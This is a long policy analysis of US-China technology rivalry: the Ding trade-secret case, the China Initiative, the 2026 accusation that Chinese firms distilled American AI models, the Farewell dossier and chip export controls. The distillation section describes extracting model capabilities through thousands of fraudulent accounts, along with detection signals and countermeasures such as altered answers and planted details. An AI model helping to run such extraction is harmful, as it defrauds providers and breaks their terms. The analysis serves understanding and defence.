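Trade-secret theft requires that the thief intend to benefit someone other than the owner and know that the owner will be harmed. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an "instrumentality" or agent of one. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have ordered or even known about the theft, Courthouse News reported.

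Prosecutors told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came only later, from September to December 2023. They might have argued that he committed a new theft when he downloaded the files that December, but Chhabria said they hadn't put that case to the jury.

In June 2026 Judge Chhabria let the theft convictions stand, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). The evidence showed that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble",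 according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

S. 4615 would treat every Chinese company as a foreign instrumentality, so an intention to benefit Rongshu or Zhisuan would probably meet the intent requirement for economic espionage. But intelligence agencies would then learn little from a conviction about whether the Chinese state was involved, which is what they most want to know.

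On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports as $2,500 and *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports as $25,000. Anthony Levandowski got 18 months in 2020 for taking Google's self-driving car secrets, in a case with no connection to China. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a Californian company, including files on missile-detection technology, got 46 months, according to the Department of Justice.

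Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities, according to Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The four investment entities use MiraclePlus's Chinese name. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google.

It is doubtful that China gained much from the secrets. Prosecutors produced no evidence that Ding sent them to anyone, or even opened the notes after uploading them. They argued that the documents would have let him skip much of the work of designing a supercomputer, but a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could use them to rebuild Google's system or parts of it. Investors had also turned down Ding and Rongshu's chairman in April 2023, one investor because the technical explanation was too thin.

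### The China Initiative

At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Many Chinese American scientists had the same suspicion about the China Initiative, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched in November 2018 to make prosecutors give priority to Chinese trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. Prosecutors also had to look for "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers, whom China might use to obtain technology.

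The Initiative had real successes. In November 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from American companies. He had lured their engineers to China by inviting them to give talks. A judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

Its university cases went much worse. In many of them, prosecutors accused researchers of hiding Chinese affiliations on grant forms, not of stealing anything. They charged Anming Hu, a nanotechnology expert at the University of Tennessee, with defrauding NASA in this way. The FBI admitted at his trial that it had watched him for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. The jury could not agree, and in 2021 the judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he intended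 to deceive NASA. A few months later the Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT.

According to AIP, the department defended such cases by arguing that concealment was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even when nothing was stolen. That may be true of the effort as a whole, but a court has to judge what one defendant did and intended.

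Guo, Aloe and Hao of *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 Initiative cases and more than 150 defendants in December 2021. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. The conviction rate somewhat understates the government's success, because some cases were still open and many defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

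In a survey by Xie and colleagues, published in 2023, 72 per cent of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. Researchers at Stanford found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by about 75 per cent after the Initiative began, with most going to China. The pandemic and better Chinese salaries must explain some of that rise, so nobody knows exactly how many people the Initiative drove out. An experienced researcher who moves to Beijing legally may take more useful knowledge than Ding's PDFs contained.

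The Biden administration ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, said he had found no sign that prejudice drove its decisions, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception. Supporters think the government gave up a useful tool because of its name. In September 2024 the House voted 237–180 for a bill to create a similar programme aimed at the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not take it up.

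Prosecutions, including Ding's, continued after the Initiative ended. In late 2025 a jury convicted Ji Wang, a fibre-laser expert, of economic espionage for stealing defence research to start a business in China. Prosecutors have had less success against Chinese companies. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group. The law firm Sidley observed that criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*).

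### Moving counterintelligence towards private laboratories

David Feith wants counterintelligence to focus more on the private laboratories that now have much of the valuable technology. American counterintelligence developed around government departments and defence contractors, whose staff hold security clearances and expect vetting. An AI start-up may have no cleared staff and no security team.

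Ding's case gives Feith's argument some support. Google could see the uploads but not the messages to Rongshu, while the FBI could have obtained the messages but had no reason to look. They combined their information only after an outsider's tip, two days before Ding's flight. An FBI officer who already worked with Google's security team might have told Fuller on 8 December that a large upload, followed by a video call from a dark room, justified searching the past year's logs.

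But Google is one of the richest companies in the world, and it already had the logs, the location alarm and trained investigators but failed to use them. A government briefing might not have changed that. Contact with the FBI would probably help a company of 50 people more, but Feith says the government has trouble finding companies like that.

Civil-liberties objections are more serious. A company can read its employees' work accounts without a warrant, and if it routinely passed the results to the FBI, the government would get information that it would otherwise need a judge's permission to collect. Most of the 200 innocent people in the screening example would then have an FBI file. One safeguard would be to let the government share warnings freely with the laboratories, but let the laboratories report employees' names only when they had specific evidence of theft.

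Laboratories would also have to avoid harming recruitment the way the Initiative did. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, found that in 2022 people with first degrees from Chinese universities made up 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with first degrees from American universities. If closer contact with the FBI made many of them leave, the harm to American laboratories could outweigh the benefit of protecting their secrets.

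Even perfect monitoring of employees would cover only some of the ways technology reaches China. Chinese firms can hire engineers away from chipmaking equipment companies or copy much of what a model can do by sending it questions from abroad, and neither requires an employee to take a file.

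## The 2026 US accusation that Chinese firms copied American models

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American ones, on an industrial scale and in breach of the American companies' terms of use. American AI companies had noticed the copying first, in their own customer records, and had been telling officials about it for months.

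### What the agencies allege

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.AI). The agencies write that these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to companies using unauthorised access to extract abilities that American developers had restricted.

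The table summarises the charges. The details on Zhipu come from *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Company | Period | American models | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agents |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18, including Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering, mathematics |
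| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding, agents |
| Zhipu | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies state as fact that the companies copied American models, but say only that they "likely" did so with the Chinese government's awareness. If the agencies used the intelligence community's standard scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out, saying that Beijing knew about the copying is also a much weaker charge than saying that it directed it.

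In the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies don't explain how they know any of this. The only footnote cites DeepSeek's own V3 report. The agencies describe software and purchasing arrangements inside the Chinese companies that an American provider would be unlikely to see in its logs, so they probably had sources besides those logs. These could be secret, or they could be public material such as job advertisements.

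The dates in the DeepSeek entry are also a problem. The agencies write that DeepSeek used the 12 American models to train V3 and R1, which it released in December 2024 and January 2025. At most three of the 12 (GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini") existed by then. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, which is late to count as "mid-2025". The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek updated both. But in that case the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained the original versions, which were the ones that surprised Washington. The list also omits o1, the model R1 nearly matched.

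Moonshot's list has odd entries too. The agencies list "Nano Banana" and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image separately, though the first is a nickname for the second. They also include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without a false account. These entries suggest that the agencies merged lists from several places without checking them closely, though they don't make the accusation false.

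### From company records to a public advisory

Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024, according to the law and policy website Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation.

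On 12 February 2026, OpenAI released a memo to the same committee alleging that DeepSeek had continued to copy from ChatGPT over the past year, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Google reported similar attempts against Gemini that month. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators that people affiliated with Alibaba had run a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

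| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | June 2026 |

DeepSeek, the company officials have discussed most, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the February total. It may have preferred other providers' models. The Special Competitive Studies Project warns in its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, that nobody has independently verified these counts and that they cover different periods.

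In a memo on 23 April, between Anthropic's two disclosures, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of industrial-scale distillation. He wrote that the government had information about the campaigns, but the accusation appeared to rest on American companies' suspicions, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department then sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments; the cable also mentioned Moonshot and MiniMax (TechRadar).

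Anthropic said that in some cases other companies had seen the same people behaving in the same way on their platforms, and that it was passing technical details to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinating through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. By September, officials had been hearing from the companies for at least seven months. Much of the charge repeated by the White House, three agencies and Congress may therefore come from the same few companies' logs, so their agreement is not necessarily independent confirmation.

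### Recognising distillation

A single prompt sent to collect training data usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of one that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which thousands of honest customers might send. The company became suspicious because hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

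Providers therefore have to link accounts before they can judge the traffic. Anthropic did this for DeepSeek partly through shared payment methods and closely matched timing. The Alibaba figures show why it matters. The campaign ran for 45 days, so:

28.8 million ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

That is an unremarkable amount for a programmer, and only the total is extraordinary.

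The next step is to compare what the linked accounts ask for. Someone building a training set wants many examples of a few things in the same format, while ordinary customers' requests vary more. Some requests are also more useful for training than for anything else. Anthropic caught some accounts asking Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, and others having it grade answers against fixed criteria, which can be used to train another model by trial and error. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for heavy use that doesn't fit the subscription type.

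These signs can mislead, because a researcher running a benchmark or a company rewriting every product description in its catalogue also sends thousands of similar requests in a short time. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that leading American companies monitor misuse with mixed success, because stricter checks also make their products harder to use (Toner, 2026).

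### Tracing the accounts to a company

Anthropic said it had attributed each of the three February campaigns with "high confidence", using network addresses, technical details attached to requests, and signs that accounts ran on the same equipment. The request details led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

The MiniMax evidence is the most convincing because Anthropic found the campaign while it was still under way. It could compare the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public plans, and then watch MiniMax release the model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, the accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. A business using Claude for everyday work would seldom switch that quickly.

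A provider can see a customer's requests and the model's answers, but not whether the customer trained a model on them. Programmers at Chinese laboratories also use American models to write software, and the agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal development. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so even that ordinary use would break its rules. A false account linked to a Chinese laboratory is therefore good evidence of unauthorised access but weaker evidence of distillation. Hundreds of thousands of requests for written-out reasoning are better evidence of distillation, because few programmers need that many.

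Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and has long supported export controls. In its February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. Publishing the logs would let others check its work, but would expose customers' data and its own detection methods. An independent auditor could examine a sample in private instead.

Published Chinese papers allow the accusation to be checked without relying on American companies. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them and producing 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025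 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller models. Another Reuters report, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that researchers linked to the Chinese army use distillation widely.

These papers leave little doubt that Chinese researchers distill American models, sometimes openly. But most of the work that Reuters describes produced small or specialised models, and a company that wanted to hide how it built its best model would be unlikely to publish a paper about it.

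### The advice to companies

The agencies recommend that American companies get better at detecting distillation, share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. The Senate's intelligence bill would support this sharing with a pilot scheme at the NSA.

Altering answers is the most contentious suggestion. The Next Web objected that a company would be giving worse service to people it only suspected, and that innocent customers would have no way of knowing. The agencies do advise informing legitimate researchers. Altered answers could also affect the tests of Chinese and American models discussed earlier, because a provider that mistook a benchmark run for distillation could lower its own model's score without anyone noticing. Blocking an account is fairer because a customer who loses access can complain.

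### Why likeness proves little

Outsiders who can't see a provider's logs often compare the models' answers. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, and researchers have suspected other Chinese models because their answers resemble Claude's. These similarities are weak evidence of copying because they can have innocent causes. ChatGPT's writing has spread across the web since 2022, and developers train on the same websites, textbooks and public collections of chatbot conversations. In December 2023, users found that Google's Gemini sometimes claimed, in Chinese, to be a model made by the Chinese company Baidu, but this didn't show that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

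The value of a likeness depends on how much more often it appears in distilled models than in others:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the likeness if distilled ÷ chance if not distilled)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 60 per cent of other new models do too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so someone who thought a model was 50 per cent likely to have been distilled from Claude should raise that estimate only to 60 per cent after seeing it call itself Claude.

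A provider can get much better evidence by putting rare, harmless made-up details into its answers to suspected accounts and checking whether a model released later repeats them. If half of distilled models repeated such a detail and only one in a thousand others did, the likelihood ratio would be 500, and someone who had thought distillation as likely as not should become 99.8 per cent sure of it. The agencies propose altering answers to spoil the training data, but the altered answers could also serve as evidence. This works only if those answers stay off the public web, where other developers might collect them. It would also show only that a developer had trained on some of the answers, not how much they had helped.

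### Does distillation explain China's progress?

Beyond alleging that the six companies copied American models, the agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, and say that its scale and sophistication indicate this. This is weak evidence, because a company can use distillation heavily and still benefit only moderately from it.

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP reached a similar conclusion. In the third finding of their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they wrote that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees had begun work in April, looking at how American companies use Chinese open-weight models and where those models come from.

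Much of the public evidence for that finding also appears in the agencies' advisory, which the committees cite. The companies that gave the committees documents and briefings (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool) use Chinese models and could know little about how those models were trained. The committees also consulted American AI developers and received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex. These sources may include better evidence, but the public can't assess it.

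A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. Each side has a motive for its view, since American export controls look more successful if copying is the main cause, and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

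The timing doesn't fit the official's view well. SCSP's report includes approximate scores from Epoch AI's index of model ability, read off a chart. The best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points, and a later comparison of Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 put it at 5. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or near the start of the campaigns the agencies describe, and the gap widened during 2025, when several of those campaigns were running. Earlier copying may have gone undetected, and the gap might have grown further without distillation. SCSP concludes that benchmark scores can't be used to separate the effect of copying from China's own progress.

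Some of the progress can't have come from American models' answers. Those answers contain text and code, but don't show how the developer arranged the model's sub-networks or scheduled traffic between chips. DeepSeek had to work out for itself how to train V3 on chips with slowed links. R1-Zero also learned mathematics by trial and error, without a teacher model, although the model it started from may have learned something from American outputs.

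It is harder to tell how much the most recent models depend on copying. According to DW, Kimi K3 matches or beats Claude in some tests. A model trained only to imitate another would rarely outperform it, so Moonshot must have added something, even if it used Fable 5 as the agencies say. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits within months of Mythos Preview. Access to Mythos Preview was restricted, so Zhipu had no ordinary way to query it, though GLM-5.3 may have learned from weaker American models.

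The number of exchanges, whether large or small, is not a reliable measure of how much a model learned from them. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes training small models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, which made them much better at mathematics. A few hundred thousand good answers can therefore teach a valuable skill to a model that already has broad knowledge from its main training. The Jiao Tong paper, according to Reuters, describes a similar attempt with about 5,000.

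This also bears on DeepSeek's famous training cost. The agencies call the $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of the data. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, at $15 per million (both assumed figures):

150,000 × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $4,500

Even if DeepSeek took a hundred times as much from other providers, paying for the answers would have raised its published figure by less than a tenth. The agencies' argument is stronger if they mean what American companies spent developing the abilities. DeepSeek would then have saved on research, but that figure never included research.

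Distillation probably saved Chinese developers months of work, particularly in reasoning and programming. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be reused many times, which matters to a company short of chips. The public evidence does not show that distillation was the main cause of China's progress, and it suggests that distillation was not the main cause of DeepSeek's rise in 2024.

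### Evidence that could decide it

The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers. Researchers call this an ablation. If the company also has an earlier model for comparison, then:

distillation's share of the gain = (score with − score without) ÷ (score with − earlier model's score)

If, to use invented scores, the earlier model scored 40, the new one 60, and the new one trained without American answers 52, those answers would account for 8 of the 20 points gained, or 40 per cent. Moonshot or Alibaba may already have run such tests, since developers routinely check which data help. An intelligence agency that obtained the results would learn more from them than from any number of account logs.

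American researchers could approximate the test with public material. They could take an open-weight Chinese model from before its final stages of training, train one copy on answers from Claude and another on examples made without any American model, and then compare the two. Anthropic could supply the kind of answers its suspects had requested. The comparison would still not show how long a developer would have needed to produce equally good examples by itself, and that delay matters most for policy.

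Kratsios argued in the April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If providers cut off most of the copying, a widening gap between new American and Chinese models over the following year would support his argument, while Chinese developers keeping pace would weaken it. Chip supplies and American progress would also change during that year, so one year's result could not settle the matter.

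### The legal position

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. A company that breaks these terms risks a lawsuit for breach of contract, but an American provider would have to prove who controlled the accounts and then collect damages from a company in China.

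Other laws are hard to apply to distillation. American copyright protects human authorship, so a model's answers usually get little protection. Trade-secret law forbids obtaining a secret by misrepresentation, which might cover using a false account. But it allows reverse engineering, and a provider would struggle to show that answers it sells to the public are secret. The provider would have a stronger case over model reasoning that it deliberately hides from customers. Using false identities and payment details might also break fraud laws, whatever the customer did with the answers. Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote about the Alibaba case for Fortune in June. According to the Fudan article, both houses of Congress were advancing bills against the practice.

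American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official who knew of the exchange, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where there was theft, but promised nothing specific. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese factories, though Reuters found no government document telling companies to distill American models.

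The defence is partly right, because Western laboratories also use Chinese models as teachers, as the investment firm Sequoia Capital describes in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The difference is permission, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, while Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China at all. American companies are not in a perfect position to complain about unauthorised training data either, since authors, artists and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* noted.

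Washington can also punish a company by blacklisting it, without proving anything in court. Zhipu is already on the Entity List. Freifeld reported that, as of June 2026, the Commerce Department had held off listing DeepSeek to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, although an interagency committee considered the company a national security risk. That month the department instead restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models, fearing that Chinese military intelligence might use them. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for customers everywhere.

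## Sharing with allies: the Farewell papers and the controls on chipmaking machines

The US government can stop an American company from selling to China by itself, but the machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, and Japanese firms make much of the other equipment in a chip factory. To keep these machines out of China, American officials have to persuade allied governments to block sales, which may require sharing secrets with them. Allies also have intelligence that the United States lacks. In the 1980s, France gave the United States its best evidence of Soviet technology theft.

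### What the Farewell papers showed

Vladimir Vetrov was an engineer and KGB officer in Moscow who assessed the foreign technology his colleagues collected. In spring 1981 he began passing papers to the DST, France's domestic security service, which called him Farewell. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) puts the total at 4,000 documents, and *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) puts it at some 4,000 pages. The DST was poorly equipped to work in Moscow, so the CIA supplied a pen for photographing documents and helped watch for KGB surveillance. President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa that July.

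Gus Weiss, an economist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, had suspected a Soviet master plan since the early 1970s, but intelligence officials had told him that they had no evidence, no sources and no instruction to look. The papers proved him right. Weiss writes that since 1970 the KGB's technology officers, called Line X, had obtained thousands of documents and product samples, with heavy American losses in radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors. He writes that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection requests. The papers named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations abroad and gave more than 100 leads to people the officers had recruited.

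Much American technology had leaked through allied countries, where the FBI could not easily see it. According to Oleson, many successful operations targeted the Japanese and European offices of American companies. Line X officers in Tokyo often sent Moscow a ton of documents every two weeks, and East European services supplied about half of Line X's material.

The papers also showed that the Soviet Union was much further behind in computers than the CIA had believed. For a decade, Line X had obtained most of the items on its list without closing that gap, so the number of items stolen is a poor measure of how much the thief gained.

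### Expulsions and tighter controls

CIA director William Casey sent his deputy to Europe to warn NATO governments. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983. Oleson reports that over the next year other countries expelled another 150 Line X officers, and the KGB hurriedly withdrew 200 more. The papers also exposed Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at the West German aircraft maker MBB, who had given the KGB specifications of the Tornado fighter.

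At the time, most NATO countries and Japan coordinated their export controls through a committee called COCOM, founded in 1949. A member needed the others' approval to sell listed goods to communist countries, so the United States could block a sale by itself. But adding goods to the list required everyone's agreement, so the United States needed evidence it could show the other members. In April 1982 the CIA published an unclassified report on Soviet acquisition of Western technology, and the Pentagon published a fuller one in 1985. In 1984 COCOM's members tightened their rules on powerful computers and software. The Farewell papers probably helped, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland had already hardened opinion.

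Agreement on a list did not guarantee enforcement. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union machines for shaping quieter submarine propellers. An employee of a trading company involved wrote to COCOM about the sale in December 1985. Japan's trade ministry at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial and acted only in 1987, after the United States pressed it with further evidence.

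### The disputed sabotage

In January 1982, Weiss suggested to Casey that the papers had another use. They showed what technology the KGB wanted, so the CIA could supply some of it, altered to pass inspection and fail later. Weiss, who took part in the operation and was proud of it, claims that altered chips reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

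Thomas Reed, another member of Reagan's staff, gave a more dramatic version in a 2004 memoir. He wrote that the CIA had planted faulty software in the pipeline's controls and caused a huge explosion in Siberia in 1982. William Safire told the story in a newspaper column that the Taipei Times (2004) reprinted. Safire had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon White House, and Reed had served with Weiss under Reagan, so these accounts are not independent.

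The main text of Oleson's history presents the explosion as fact, but its notes give good reasons to doubt it. The political scientist Thomas Rid found no press reports from 1982 confirming the explosion, and judged the evidence too weak to consider the case proven. A former KGB official denied it, and the US government has released nothing to support it.

The dates also cast doubt on the story. Casey heard Weiss's proposal in January, the altered goods began to ship a few months later, and Reed said the software ran normally for four or five months. An explosion before late summer is therefore very unlikely, yet some versions date it to April or June. Weiss's own article doesn't mention an explosion. The CIA probably did feed the KGB altered goods, but the explosion probably did not happen as Reed described it.

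### What it cost France

Vetrov was arrested for stabbing a KGB colleague to death in a Moscow park in February 1982, not because of the sharing. Investigators discovered his spying only while he was in custody. Weiss and Oleson say the Soviet Union executed him in 1983, but a later biography by Sergei Kostin and Eric Raynaud dates the execution to January 1985. If that date is right, Vetrov was still alive in a Soviet prison when France expelled the 47 officials, and the expulsions may have helped the KGB work out who had betrayed it.

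The French blamed the CIA for exposing their source, according to Oleson. Within four years of sharing the papers with the United States, Mitterrand came to suspect that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to test whether France would hand them over. Yves Bonnet, the head of the DST, lost his job in 1985. Weiss calls the suspicion mistaken, and both governments denied it.

### Persuading the Dutch and the Japanese

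COCOM ended in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales, so Washington now has to persuade the few countries that matter one at a time.

The most important is the Netherlands, the home of ASML. This company dominates the market for advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. The finest detail they can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather:

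finest detail ≈ 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

ASML's immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5:

DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. SMIC makes Huawei's dies this way, which is why the US government wants to control older machines as well as the newest ones.

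American officials began pressing the Dutch over EUV in 2018. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the White House had given the prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence report on what might follow if China obtained ASML's technology, during his visit in July 2019. Shortly after the visit, the Dutch government decided not to renew the company's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. Nobody has published the report, so outsiders can't tell whether it influenced the decision or whether the pressure would have been enough without it.

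| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts its own firms' sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines in China |
| July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for newer immersion DUV machines |
| October 2023 | The United States extends its rules to two older ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories |
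| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over the licensing of those two models |
| April 2025 | The Netherlands adds some measuring and inspection equipment |

The 2023 measures followed talks in Washington that January, and none of the three governments has said what intelligence it shared. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch trade minister gave the country's own reasons: Dutch goods should not contribute to unwanted military uses, and the Netherlands should avoid strategic dependence on others and keep its technological lead. The letter named neither China nor ASML.

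A government that receives secret intelligence normally needs the sender's permission to pass it on, so ASML may have lost sales because of evidence it never saw. Agencies can reduce this problem with a tear line, a mark in a classified report below which they rewrite the text so it can be shared more widely. But a version safe enough to show a company may leave out the details that would convince it.

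ASML and the Dutch government had information of their own. ASML's engineers service its machines in Chinese factories, so the company knows which machines a customer has and which parts wear out, and has some idea how hard the factory is running. Those records would be very useful to analysts who estimate SMIC's output from its equipment. ASML could also see Chinese customers stocking up before new controls took effect. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that China accounted for about 36 per cent of ASML's sales in 2024 and that the company expects about 20 per cent this year.

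### The prototype in Shenzhen

Lithography technology can also reach China through engineers who have worked on the machines. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype, finished in early 2025, takes up almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip when the article was published.

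Most of the account comes from two anonymous people who know the project. They said the government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but that 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. At that pace China would not reach the same stage until 2043, but it can copy a design that already works. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that meaningful progress would require a light source that is powerful, reliable and fairly clean. The published details do not show whether the Chinese light source meets those conditions.

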